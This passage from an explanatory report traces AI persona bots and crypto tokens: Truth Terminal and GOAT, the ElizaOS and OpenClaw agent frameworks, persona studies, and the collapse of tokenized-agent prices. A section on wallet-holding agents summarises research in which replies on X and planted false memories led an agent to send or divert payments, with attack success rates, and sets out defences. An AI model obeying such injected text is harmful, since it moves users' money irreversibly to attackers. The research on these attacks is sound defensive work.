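According to Fortune (2024), Dogecoin, which has a much larger market, also rose by 15 per cent after Elon Musk mentioned a proposed government department whose initials match the coin's ticker, and by 24 per cent in the days after he endorsed Trump. Explaining why traders buy a token when a famous account mentions it does not require a theory of machine persuasion.

A single 30 per cent rise can't explain GOAT's valuation, since it would have taken the token only from $1.8 million to about $2.3 million. Reaching $300 million would have required almost twenty such rises in a row. The bot kept posting about the token, which may have produced several of them. Holders also had a reason to promote what they owned. In Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin*, Ayrey says that the coin "creates an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide".

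Press coverage came too late to have started the rise. Know Your Meme found that discussion spread widely only after the price spiked on 16 October, when one X user asked how GOAT had reached $300 million without anyone telling them. After that, coverage and price rises could reinforce each other. Coinspeaker reports that Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, speculated about a $1 billion market capitalisation, which gave traders a target and another story to share.

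Andreessen's fame helped traders promote GOAT. According to CoinDesk, they pitched it as the first token with both venture capital backing and an AI endorsement. The claim of venture capital backing was misleading, because Andreessen had given his grant to the bot three months before the token existed. His name still made the bot sound more important than an anonymous joke account. The effect of his name can't be separated from that of the AI endorsement, because most buyers would have learned about both at once.

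Belief in the bot's independence also supported the price. The Defiant describes doubts on 20 October about who had typed "grouops" instead of "groups". These doubts briefly cut GOAT's market value by $200 million, although the token's supply and trading rules had not changed. Most of the value returned after Ayrey's explanation. This suggests that many buyers were paying for a story about an AI, although some of the selling was probably panic about other people's reactions.

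The wider market was rising too. By 24 October, AI memecoins were together worth more than $2 billion, and Solana had a record of almost 9 million daily users, according to Fortune (2024). GOAT caused some of this growth because its success prompted imitators. Trump's election victory set off a separate rally in November, when Bitcoin rose from around $70,000 to nearly $85,000 in less than a week, according to *Bitcoin brushes $85,000 in new all-time high* (McGrath, 2024). GOAT roughly doubled between 25 October and its peak on 17 November, and it might never have reached a billion dollars without the rally.

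Coordinated buying may also have raised GOAT's valuation. Gafarov studied 200,443 pump.fun launches over 88 hours in September 2026 and identified 23,710 groups of wallets that appeared to act together. Known group members bought earlier than other buyers and took out more money than similarly active wallets, while late buyers lost money overall. GOAT's ownership looked unusually broad in October 2024, when Blockworks found that the ten largest holders had only 10.1 per cent of the supply. That makes control by a few large holders less likely, but it doesn't rule out coordination, because one person can own many wallets.

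On 21 October, after the price had been falling, the bot posted "The ticker is $GOAT". Some traders suspected that Ayrey had intervened to support the price, according to Wikipedia's *Draft:Truth Terminal*, an unpublished article. He controlled the account and had a financial motive, since the difference between $0.20 and $0.38 per token was worth $225,000 to someone with 1.25 million GOAT.

There is no direct evidence that Ayrey wrote the post. "The ticker is" is a stock phrase among crypto traders, who were sending the bot messages all day, so a language model could easily have produced it. The price also recovered around the time he explained the typo, which addressed the traders' actual complaint. Ayrey had said that he kept his holdings low to avoid being captured by greed, and Hoang reports that he planned to give some of his GOAT away and hand the wallet to another custodian. These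 statements count somewhat in his favour. But if he chose which of the bot's drafts to publish, he could have supported the price without writing the post, and the public record can't show whether he did.

### Gifts and Fartcoin

People began giving the bot GOAT after an X user prompted it to provide a Solana address, according to Arkham. On 15 October the wallet held $656,000, about 97 per cent of it in GOAT.

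Within two weeks of the launch, the wallet contained more than 300 different tokens, most of them worthless. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard. Anyone who looked it up would see the names of the coins in it, so sending coins there was a cheap way to advertise them.

The largest gift at that point was SCOOP. Fans had searched the conversations between the two Claudes and found a plan for a memecoin in which the speaker would keep half the supply. Someone created the token and sent half the supply to the bot. That half was worth more than $7 million early one morning and $4.4 million later that morning.

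SCOOP shows how misleading the wallet's total could be. At the higher price, the whole supply was worth about $14 million, so the bot's half was worth about $7 million on paper. If a hypothetical trading pool had held 2 per cent of the supply and a matching $280,000, selling the bot's half into it would have yielded about $269,000, less than 4 per cent of its paper value. No realistic pool could have absorbed half of a new token's supply at anything near the market price.

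SCOOP became worth about $14 million because fans linked it to the bot and sent half the supply to the bot's wallet, apparently before any endorsement. That is more than GOAT was worth when the bot endorsed it. A connection with the bot's story was enough to create millions of dollars in paper value, though not hundreds of millions.

Fartcoin eventually became larger than either. An unidentified person launched it on pump.fun in October 2024. The bot endorsed it, and by 19 December its market capitalisation had passed $1 billion, according to Fortune. It peaked at $2.4 billion the following month.

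Truth Terminal supported both GOAT and Fartcoin, but their prices diverged. When Fartcoin passed $1 billion in December, GOAT had lost more than 60 per cent of its value in a month. This difference would be hard to explain if the bot's support had been the main influence on both prices by then. It seems more likely that the bot brought tokens to traders' attention, and traders then moved from an old joke to a newer one.

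Fartcoin probably also raised the value of the wallet, which reached about $37.5 million on paper in December. At the price on 19 December, 1.93 million GOAT would have been worth just under $1 million, less than 3 per cent of that total. Other gifts made up the rest, and Fartcoin was probably a large part of it, since Ayrey announced a private sale of some Fartcoin in January. A private sale avoids pushing the price down in a public pool, though a buyer who knows this will normally expect a discount.

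### The hack of Ayrey's account

In late October 2024, hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account, which was separate from the bot's. They used it to promote a token called Infinite Backrooms (IB), named after his website. The token's market capitalisation reached $25 million before falling 98 per cent, and the hackers made about $600,000, according to *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token* (Thuo, 2024).

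Thuo attributes the hack to a SIM swap at Ayrey's mobile carrier. In a SIM swap, an attacker gets the carrier to move the victim's phone number to a SIM card the attacker controls. The attacker then receives any log-in or password-reset codes sent by text message and can use them to take over accounts linked to that number.

The hackers' proceeds were only 2.4 per cent of the token's peak market capitalisation of $25 million. A 98 per cent fall in price removes about 86 per cent of the dollars in a constant-product pool. If the hackers took all of that money, the pool would have held about $700,000 at the peak, which was enough to support that valuation. Other people probably sold as well, so the real pool may have been larger.

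The hack is also evidence about how much GOAT's rise depended on the bot's writing. A post from Ayrey's trusted account and a name from the Truth Terminal story were enough to draw hundreds of thousands of dollars into IB, without months of earlier posts by a language model. The hackers sold their tokens for $600,000, close to the paper value of all the GOAT in the bot's wallet two weeks earlier.

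## How does the software that runs persona agents work?

Ayrey put Truth Terminal together himself, but many of the developers who followed him used an agent framework. This is software that connects a language model to memory, social media accounts, wallets and other tools and runs the model in a loop. The main example is ElizaOS, which came out of ai16z, a crypto project whose name parodies Andreessen's firm. ElizaOS users built personas such as Marc AIndreessen, a parody of Andreessen. Gao, Walters and colleagues (2025) stress in *Eliza* that every part of the framework is an ordinary computer program under its user's control.

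ElizaOS sends text to a separate language model, either one from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic or an open one such as Llama, and acts on the text that comes back. Operators therefore usually create a character by prompting, whereas Ayrey fine-tuned a model to create his.

### The character file

An ElizaOS persona starts as a single file. According to elizaOS's *Character Interface*, only a name and a short biography are required. The operator can add character traits, topics, sample conversations, sample posts, documents for the agent to draw on, and separate style rules for chat and social media. The file also lists plugins, which are add-on packages that let the agent use X, a wallet or another service.

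The documentation describes the sample conversations as training, but they only add text to the prompt, so deleting them removes their influence.

Suppose an operator wants to run a persona called Bosun, a ship's cat with strong political views. The biography might read "has served on eleven ships and trusted none of their captains". The style rules might call for short sentences and no emoji, and the operator would include plugins for X and Solana.

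### Memory and retrieval

ElizaOS saves the messages it handles in a database, along with an embedding of each one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. To compare two lists, a and b, the software calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. The similarity is 24 / 25, or 0.96, for the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. A sample search in elizaOS's *Memory and State* returns up to ten memories with a similarity of at least 0.75. If somebody asks Bosun about herring, the search can find a conversation about fish from months ago, even if it doesn't contain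 the word "herring".

The software can also retrieve memories by keyword or date. By default, it considers the last 32 messages of the current conversation, though the sample code includes fewer if they exceed roughly 3,000 words. The guide also suggests letting memories fade by multiplying each one's importance by e^(−age / 7 days). A week-old memory then keeps 37 per cent of its original importance, and a four-week-old one keeps less than 2 per cent.

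Retrieval helps a persona stay consistent and recognise accounts it often interacts with. It can also make a habit self-sustaining, as Truth Terminal's access to its own posts probably did.

### Context, actions and evaluation

Gao and colleagues divide the rest of the work among three kinds of component. Providers add current information to the prompt, such as the time or the contents of a wallet. One built-in provider uses recent messages to calculate how bored the agent should be. Actions are things the agent can do, such as replying or exchanging one crypto token for another. Evaluators run after a response to extract facts worth keeping or check progress towards a goal.

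The model chooses actions by name, and ordinary code carries them out. Each action has synonyms, so a request to "trade" tokens runs the same code as a request to "swap" them. The model can't perform an action that no plugin provides, so an operator who chooses the plugins also limits what the agent can do.

The Solana plugin described by Gao and colleagues can transfer and swap tokens and use pump.fun. It calculates how much to spend on a purchase at low, medium or high conviction, and it assigns trust scores to tokens and to the people who recommend them. In the sample code for a swap, the program blocks the trade if the trust score is below a minimum. This check runs without human involvement, but it depends on the score being accurate.

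The plugin needs the wallet's private key to send money. With only the public key, it runs in read-only mode, according to elizaOS documentation. The private key is kept in the software's settings, not in the model's prompt. The operator normally puts it there, so an "agent's wallet" in ElizaOS is usually one that a person controls and a program can also sign transactions from.

### From a mention to a payment

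Suppose Bosun's operator offers a weekly prize of 0.01 SOL for the best limerick about herring. Ann posts a limerick and her Solana address on X, mentioning Bosun. The steps below follow elizaOS's *Message Processing Flow*, with the X and wallet plugins added.

1. The X plugin finds Ann's post and passes it to the main program, which checks that Bosun did not write it.
2. The program saves the post to memory with an embedding. It does this before deciding whether the post deserves an answer.
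3. A small, cheap model decides whether Bosun should respond. Direct messages skip this step and go straight to a response.
4. Providers gather the context, including Bosun's character, recent messages, what the program knows about Ann and the wallet balance.
5. A larger model writes its reasoning, a list of actions and the text of a reply. Here the actions are a reply and a transfer, and the text might be "Acceptable. The captain would have hated it." If the reasoning or the list of actions is missing, the program asks again, up to three times.
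6. If a newer message has arrived in the same conversation, the program discards this response and deals with the newer one.
7. The wallet plugin works out the amount and the address, signs the transfer with the private key and sends it. The X plugin publishes the reply.
8. Evaluators record that Ann won the prize and update Bosun's relationship with her.

No person takes part in any of these steps. A person could approve each reply after it is written and before it is published, as Ayrey did. The sample code for original posts in elizaOS's *Developer Guide* generates a text, checks its length and publishes it. An operator could review drafts in a test mode that simulates posting without publishing. Gao and colleagues list human-in-the-loop support for elizaOS in a comparison table but don't describe how it works, so an operator who wants to approve posts has to arrange it.

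By default, the plugin does not publish original posts but answers mentions automatically. When an operator switches posting on, the agent posts every 90 to 180 minutes, or about 11 times a day, which is few enough for a person to read every draft easily. The interaction settings allow up to ten responses every 15 to 30 minutes, or 480 to 960 a day before X's own limits apply. Reading all of those would be a full-time job, so operators of busy accounts have a strong reason to let replies go out unread.

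The plugin can also join conversations that nobody invited it to. It scores each post in its feed as

3 × author + 2 × recency + 5 × relevance

where each factor runs from 0 to 10. An ordinary author starts at 5 and gains 2 points for verification and 1 for having more than 10,000 followers, while accounts on the operator's target list get the full 10. Recency drops by a point every two hours. If a verified author with 20,000 followers published a post of relevance 6 four hours ago, it would score 24 + 16 + 30 = 70. The operator thus influences whom the agent talks to, even without selecting a single reply.

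A person who approves payments should do so after the wallet plugin has set the amount and address but before it signs. The approver should also compare the address with the one in Ann's original post, because a message that says only "Pay Ann 0.01 SOL?" wouldn't show that the address had been substituted. Sample dialogues from elizaOS don't include this approval step. In one, a user asks the agent to send 1 SOL to an address, and the agent agrees to send it right away.

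The framework appealed to people more for these connections than for any gain in intelligence. On GAIA, a test of practical problem-solving for AI assistants, three ElizaOS agents that voted on each answer scored 19 per cent in early 2025. Gao and colleagues list GPT-4o at 29 per cent and the best system in their comparison at 49 per cent. They also report that projects building on ElizaOS had a combined market capitalisation above $20 billion on 1 January 2025. That is the paper value of whole projects; ElizaOS bots managed a little over $25 million in assets, according to *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025).

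### Virtuals and OpenClaw

Virtuals Protocol combines creating an agent with selling a token. A developer enters a name, a description and a symbol, and the platform creates a crypto token for the agent. The result is a tokenized agent, an AI persona sold to the public with a token that bears its name or is said to represent a share in it. Early pricing works much as it does on pump.fun, except that buyers pay in the platform's own token, VIRTUAL, so demand for an agent's token also creates demand for VIRTUAL. An ElizaOS agent, in contrast, can run without a token.

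Virtuals' framework, G.A.M.E., emphasises planning more. The developer supplies a goal, a personality and a set of functions. One part breaks the goal into tasks, and another picks functions to carry them out. Gao and colleagues, who were promoting a competitor, classify Virtuals as closed source, though they list G.A.M.E. separately as open source. Outsiders can't fully inspect closed software, so it is harder for them to check how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the model and how much from the operator or platform.

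OpenClaw, which first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, is a general-purpose assistant that does not require crypto. Many of the agents on Moltbook, the forum that produced Crustafarianism, run on it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw divides an agent among several plain text files. SOUL.md contains the persona, AGENTS.md the operating rules and MEMORY.md the notes the agent keeps between sessions.

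A scheduler wakes the agent at set times and prompts it to follow the instructions in another file, HEARTBEAT.md. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, this happened every 20 minutes. The instructions for each wake-up were to answer comments on its posts, read 25 new posts, comment on three that interested it, upvote what it liked, follow agents it had upvoted repeatedly and perhaps write a post of its own. The scheduler prompted each return to the forum, although to an observer the agent would seem to be returning of its own accord.

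The default SOUL.md also supplies some of the language that observers find striking. It opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent that writes about becoming someone may be following its template. The file also contains an instruction to ask before acting externally when in doubt, but no code enforces it. An agent can rewrite its own SOUL.md if the operator allows it, and the default text includes only an instruction to tell the user when it does.

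### How much does the persona file matter?

Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions per agent. One agent used the default files and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four differed from it only in their SOUL.md files: Oracle was instructed to speak rarely and with certainty, Explainer to share information generously, Contrarian to argue, and Mirror to be agreeable and reserved. Another four ran on different models, and the last four had different rules about autonomy and memory.

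| What changed | Words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona file (4 agents) | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Model (4 agents) | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 | 1 to 6 |
| Autonomy and memory (4 agents) | 66 to 93 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 11 |
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 11 | 8 |

The persona file had by far the largest effect on length and tone. Explainer wrote 28 times as many words per contribution as Oracle, and Contrarian used about three times as many phrases of disagreement as the default agent. These results partly reflect how extreme the instructions were, such as telling Oracle to say little. A milder persona might have changed length and tone less than switching models did.

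The paper's abstract describes personality as the dominant influence, but its comparison of all 13 agents concludes that no layer dominates everywhere. The second conclusion fits the data better. The agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 each stayed in a single community, while the default agent took part in eight. Wilson and colleagues nevertheless write that the choice of model had little effect on this measure. The wake-up message may have confounded the comparison, because it told the default agent to engage according to its SOUL.md personality but told the agents on other models only to engage with the platform.

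Each condition also had just one agent. Two identical agents might have differed a lot over a week, because sampling is random and an early reply can draw an agent into a particular discussion. Without repeats, the study can't distinguish the effect of a setting from chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a 28-fold difference, but it could easily explain the finding that an agent without memory explored the most communities. The measure of disagreement is also crude, since it counts words such as "but" and "actually".

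In an earlier study of agents designed for trading, *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics*, Kruijssen and Emmons (2025) created ten agents with set scores on the Big Five, the standard five-trait model of personality. They then gave the agents a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and a 70-item Myers-Briggs test, which they describe as pseudoscientific but popular. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the assigned personality, the average across 16 measures was 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.78 for GPT-4o and o3-mini, and 0.79 for o1. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 130 examples of a different communication style lowered its average only slightly, to 0.76.

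The test was fairly easy, because the prompt contained the personality scores the questionnaire was meant to recover. It shows that a model can answer questions in character. The agents' descriptions also specified risk tolerance and trading style, but Kruijssen and Emmons did not test how the agents traded. An operator who writes "cautious" in a character file can expect cautious-sounding posts, but neither study shows that the agent will spend cautiously.

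### Why an agent with a wallet is easy to mislead

A language model receives its instructions and its reading matter as one body of text. Patlan and colleagues write an agent's context as

c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is what users ask, d is data from outside, k is fixed knowledge and h is the stored history. The model bases its actions on all of c, so anyone who can add text to any part of it may be able to influence those actions. On X, strangers can add to d by posting. Because the framework also saves posts, their text can end up in h.

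A model without access to the private key can't reveal it, but a thief can still take money if a message gets the model to request a payment. Patlan and colleagues connected an ElizaOS agent to X and gave it an Ethereum wallet. When a reply on X asked for a small sum, the agent sent it, first on a test network and then with real money. Labelling outside text as untrusted data stopped this attack.

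False memories were harder to stop. ElizaOS shared one memory across platforms, so after a false record was planted through Discord, the agent treated it as part of its own past and diverted payments that a user requested on X. Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attacks. Attacks through outside data almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest standard model they tested, but attacks through memory still succeeded 55 per cent of the time against the most advanced reasoning model.

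The benchmark put the false memories directly into the prompt, so these rates measure what happens after an attacker has planted one, not how often planting works. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may resist better. The underlying weakness remains as long as the model receives trusted and untrusted text together and its output can move money.

After Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples that included such attacks, the success rate on 121 memory attacks fell from 85.1 to 1.7 per cent. But the tasks were simple and single-step, and real attackers can easily adapt and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.7 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 58 per cent chance that at least one of fifty would work. Blockchain transfers are irreversible, so one success is enough to lose the money.

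The safest limits on an agent are those that the text it reads can't change. An operator can leave the wallet in read-only mode or, as elizaOS advises, use a separate wallet with limited funds. Ordinary code can cap daily spending, allow payments only to approved addresses, and hold anything else until a person approves it. Keeping each user's history separate and checking stored records before the agent relies on them makes false memories less useful to an attacker. Telling the model to ask for confirmation is a weaker protection, because the model decides whether to comply. When Patlan and colleagues tried this, well-crafted false memories often got past it.

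Patlan and colleagues count Truth Terminal as an early example of an agent in decentralised finance, but Ayrey's control of its wallet protected it from this kind of theft. Bosun has no such protection, but if its wallet never holds more than the weekly poetry prize, a thief can take at most 0.01 SOL.

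## What happened to tokenized AI agents after GOAT?

GOAT's success set off a rush of tokenized agents. In early January 2025 their tokens had a combined market capitalisation of more than $15 billion, according to The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025). Many then lost at least 90% of their value within months. The best-known example was ai16z, which its founder pitched as an AI-run venture fund. Its token's market capitalisation fell from about $2.5 billion to about $305,000 by August 2026, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'*.

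### The launches of autumn 2024

Virtuals Protocol had an audience before it launched an agent token. Its *Monthly Update* (2024) for September describes an AI girl band on TikTok with more than 500,000 followers and about 700 viewers sending gifts in each livestream. Luna, the character Virtuals built on this following, first posted on 15 October, five days after GOAT launched. The LUNA token launched the next day, according to the crypto exchange Backpack.

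ai16z launched on 24 October on daos.fun, a site where people raised money for trading funds by selling tokens. Each fund had an end date, after which holders would receive their share of the profits, according to blocmates' *A beginner’s guide to daos.fun*. Shaw Walters, the developer behind ai16z, wanted the Marc AIndreessen persona to run this one. Members would recommend investments. The software would work out how much it would have made from each person's tips, and give more weight to people with good records or large holdings.

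The real Andreessen responded on X with "GAUNTLET THROWN", and the fund's market capitalisation briefly reached $96.6 million, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024). The fund held only about $1 million in assets, so anyone who bought at the top and later redeemed at that asset value would have got back about one cent per dollar.

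Most of those assets were another of Walters's tokens, Degen Spartan AI. According to the notes from a public question session, ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024), the fund's 1 per cent management fee would be used to buy more of it. So the fund's investors supported the price of a token from the same founder, and a higher price made the fund's holdings look more valuable.

Two other agents, Zerebro and aixbt, became prominent that season. Zerebro had a token on pump.fun from 25 October and posted in much the same style as Truth Terminal, while aixbt launched through Virtuals and commented on crypto markets.

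### What the agents were supposed to do, and what they did

| Agent | Advertised role | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Marc AIndreessen (ai16z) | Investing a fund's money on its members' tips | Posted and chatted at launch. The fund's wallet traded later, but outsiders couldn't tell whether software or a person was in charge |
| Luna | A pop idol with a "sentient brain" and its own wallet | Livestreamed, posted and sent its own token to strangers |
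| aixbt | Fast, AI-driven market research | Published market commentary and trading ideas |
| Zerebro | An autonomous agent, with tools for building more agents | Posted, chatted and put out a rap album. A lawsuit disputes that it acted independently |

The gap was widest at ai16z. The project's notes from the day after launch (ai16z, 2024) say that the AI "should be able to" trade by itself, "not just have humans execute actions on his behalf". Its published Q&A promised autonomous trading "in the near future". Buyers who read these documents could have known that autonomous trading was still only planned, though the label "AI-run fund" suggested that it already existed.

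Luna paid X users who listed a wallet address in their profiles. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, credits it with the first autonomous payments by an AI agent. But Luna paid in LUNA, a token its makers created, and the payments also advertised the token. A program that hands out its makers' token is much simpler than one that invests other people's money.

The description of aixbt was the most accurate, since it was presented as a commentator and did publish commentary. It also had a wallet, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* cites a March 2025 report that about $100,000 in ether vanished from aixbt after two messages.

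Blockworks quotes Zerebro telling a public chat "$ZEREBRO good investment, trust" when the agent's own token was worth more than $320 million.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) is the most detailed study of such projects. Two of its authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, so they had little reason to make the sector look bad. The study covers ten prominent projects that claimed to use AI for investing. Three traded with pooled money, two put funds into passive strategies, and the other five offered advice or simulated trades. Even for the three that traded, the study could not confirm that the AI made the decisions, because a blockchain records a wallet's transactions but not who or what decided on them.

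In interviews with Yu and colleagues, the ElizaOS team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team said that most agents on its platform were basic connections to other services and that few were capable of advanced trading. More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals by September 2025. Both teams were describing the models available at the time, and newer ones may trade better.

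### Who made money

Founders could acquire a large share of a new token for almost nothing. *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), a proposed class action against Zerebro's two founders, follows the token from its creation. (The Yu in the title is one of the founders, not the author of the study.) In the transaction that created the token, the creator's wallet also bought 153,285,714 of the billion tokens. The complaint says that this cost effectively nothing, and pump.fun's pricing formula agrees. With 30 SOL and 1.073 billion tokens in the starting pool, a buyer who adds 5 SOL leaves

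30 × 1.073 billion / 35 = 919,714,286 tokens

and receives the other 153,285,714, exactly the number in the complaint. Fifteen per cent of Zerebro therefore cost 5 SOL, less than $1,000 at the time.

The complaint alleges that the founders soon held about 17 per cent, spread it over many wallets, then traded among those wallets to make demand look stronger and sold to the public. It claims to trace more than $12 million to exchanges and estimates the total at about $50 million.

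Some large early holdings involved no alleged deception. A week after ai16z's launch, the project disclosed in ElizaOS (2024) that one investor had held 16 per cent of the tokens and had given most of that share away to fund development. The investor kept about 5 per cent of all tokens, which would have been worth about $130 million on paper at the January peak.

Platforms earned money from trading whether prices rose or fell. Virtuals takes 1 per cent of each trade in an agent's token, normally passes 70 per cent of this fee to the agent's creator and keeps the rest, according to Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026*. Alea Research's *Spotlight* reports that Virtuals had collected nearly 13 million VIRTUAL in trading fees since October 2024, worth about $34 million at the price in mid-January 2025. Virtuals planned to spend these fees on the tokens of agents on its own platform.

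Token holders had no comparable income. Coin Bureau points out that a token doesn't by itself give its holder shares in a company, rights to the software or a claim on revenue, although Backpack's guide describes agent tokens as a form of ownership with a say in decisions. Any such rights have to come from the project's contracts, so an agent could have paying customers while its token holders received nothing. A daos.fun fund was an exception because it promised holders a payout when the fund ended, but the payout depended on the fund's assets, and ai16z's token traded at about a hundred times the value of its fund's assets.

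Without income from the agent, holders depended on later buyers, as with any memecoin. Suppose buyers put $10 million into a token over its lifetime. The founders sell free tokens for $1.5 million, and $100 million of repeated trading produces $1 million in fees. The other holders can then take out at most $7.5 million in total. Some of them will do very well, but as a group they lose at least $2.5 million, however high the price goes. Yu and colleagues compare this pattern of gains and losses to a Ponzi scheme's, but stress that they aren't accusing the platforms of running one.

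Virtuals depended even more on new buyers because people bought its agents' tokens with VIRTUAL. New demand raised the price of VIRTUAL, which made every agent's token worth more in dollars. A fall in VIRTUAL likewise made them worth less. If an agent's token lost half its value in VIRTUAL while VIRTUAL lost half its value in dollars, the holder lost 75 per cent of the token's dollar value.

### The fall

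VIRTUAL peaked on 2 January 2025 at a market value of more than $5 billion, according to BeInCrypto. The ai16z token reached its high of about $2.47 the same day, according to *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, Claim Depot's summary of the class action against the project. Yu and colleagues date ai16z's peak to 9 January, at a market value of $2.72 billion. The earlier date fits better, because The Block found that the token's price fell from $2.26 to $1.10 in the week to 13 January.

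VIRTUAL fell 48 per cent in the same week and GOAT fell 40 per cent. Of the leading agent tokens, aixbt's fell least, by 28 per cent, according to Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout*. Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled investors in AI generally, and BeInCrypto valued the agent sector at $8 billion. By March, ai16z was 92 per cent below its peak.

By then the project had changed its name to ElizaOS because Andreessen's firm objected to the old one. In October and November 2025 it also replaced its token. According to the class action complaint, the supply grew from 1.1 billion tokens to 11 billion, and existing holders received only 60 per cent of the new tokens. On these figures, holders received six new tokens for each old one but needed ten to keep their share of the supply.

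The original fund was due to expire on 24 October 2025, in the middle of this exchange. According to Yu and colleagues, its treasury had fallen from a high of $23 million to $138,957 by the end of November. In August 2026 Walters announced that the token was dead and that the remaining treasury had gone towards settling the lawsuit, whose claims he called ridiculous (The Block, *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation*, 2026).

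### What holders lost

Yu and colleagues calculated profits and losses for 925,323 wallets that had held tokens from 11 Solana projects, including ai16z, Zerebro and GOAT. By the end of February 2026, 62 per cent of the wallets had lost money and 28 per cent had made a profit. Together, the holders had a net loss of $191.7 million, after paper gains reported in the study as $2.4 billion in one passage and $3.85 billion in another.

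The net loss is small because very large gains and losses nearly cancel out. The top 1 per cent of profitable wallets, 2,590 in all, made $1.81 billion, an average of about $700,000 each. Their share was 81.4 per cent of all gains, so total gains were about $2.2 billion and total losses about $2.4 billion. The typical holder risked very little. The median ai16z wallet lost $3.93, while the most successful one made $158.2 million.

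ai16z had about 6,800 holders a week after its launch. Roughly 98 per cent of the 323,320 wallets in the study arrived later, when the price had already risen.

However, the $191.7 million is a poor estimate of what ordinary buyers lost, because the study counts any tokens that arrive in a wallet as bought at that day's price, even if they were a gift or a founder's allocation. If a founder receives free tokens worth $10 million on paper and sells them for $4 million, the method records a $6 million loss, although the founder has made $4 million. Aiccelerate DAO, a small project with 9,982 wallets, accounts for about $166 million of the net loss. One of those wallets shows a loss of $56.7 million, which may be a case of this kind.

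The method can also hide outsiders' losses. Zerebro's holders made $8.4 million as a group, even though two-thirds of them lost money. The founders' wallets count as holders, so their profits could offset many other people's losses.

### Why did prices collapse?

A general drop in crypto prices explains only part of the fall in agent tokens. It didn't start the fall, since Bitcoin stayed at about $95,000 during the first crash in January. From October 2024 to November 2025, SOL fell 54 per cent from peak to trough, while the agent tokens in the study fell 93 per cent on average. Measured in SOL, the agent tokens still lost about 85 per cent. Small tokens usually swing more than large ones, so the weak market probably did more damage than this comparison suggests.

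New tokens competed for the same buyers, sometimes within one project. The ai16z complaint alleges that Walters said in November 2024 there would be no new coin, then released one called ELIZA on 19 November. The new token passed $80 million within an hour, while an older token with the same name in lower case lost about 87 per cent.

*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated with data to September 2026) followed several hundred projects that combine AI agents and crypto. Between March 2025 and August 2026, the number with a listed token rose from 387 to 854, while their total value fell from $23.1 billion to $15.2 billion. The average value per project fell by 70 per cent, but many small newcomers would lower the average even if no older token lost value. A fixed group of 275 tokens is a better test, and it lost 36.4 per cent between April 2025 and September 2026.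 That fall is substantial, but the period begins after the worst of the crash, and the group includes large blockchain networks that have little in common with Luna or Zerebro.

Insider selling helps explain who ended up with the money but is less convincing as the cause of the crash. Yu and colleagues give peak dates for ten agent projects, and six of them fall between 2 and 14 January 2025. Founders of separate projects would have had to sell at almost the same time to cause this. More likely, traders lost interest in the whole category and insiders sold as well. According to the ai16z complaint, large holders began selling millions of dollars' worth the day after the peak, which could have turned a dip in that token's price into a collapse.

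The agents' limited abilities can't explain the timing either, since the agents were no more capable in November 2024, when prices were soaring. Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, had called them chatbots with memecoins attached and predicted that the novelty would wear off. Those limits do explain why prices fell so far. When a company's shares crash, its profits eventually attract bargain hunters, but these tokens paid nothing and the assets behind them were tiny. Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals, reached a market capitalisation of $22.7 million, but its treasury never held more than $2,244.

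### What was left in late 2026

The ElizaOS software lasted longer than its token. Walters said he would keep developing the software as an open-source project and never again link a token to it.

Many other tokens still trade, but at a fraction of their old prices. Shen and colleagues found that 195 of the 275 tokens from April 2025 were still trading in September 2026. Among a smaller group of prominent projects, the median survivor was worth 21.8 per cent of its April 2025 value, and agents for trading and other crypto finance were worth only 9 per cent of theirs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) examined 13 agent projects with listed tokens and found that Virtuals made up about 90 per cent of their combined value, while most tokens for individual applications were worth less than $1 million.

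VIRTUAL had a market capitalisation of $560 million in August 2026 (Lincoln, 2026, *Virtuals Protocol Price Reaches $0.56 (VIRTUAL)*), about a ninth of its peak. In the 30 days to 7 October, the platform kept $159,883 in fees, none of which went to token holders. At that rate, the platform would take roughly 290 years to collect fees equal to the August valuation.

Virtuals now promotes its agents mainly as workers that people and other agents can hire. An agent no longer needs its own token to take these jobs. By October 2026 the agents had completed 2.28 million jobs and earned $4.08 million, or about $1.79 per job, according to platform figures that Coin Bureau cites. Some of this activity may depend on subsidies, because in February Virtuals announced rewards of up to $1 million a month for qualifying agents.

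## Who owns an AI persona's money and answers for its acts?

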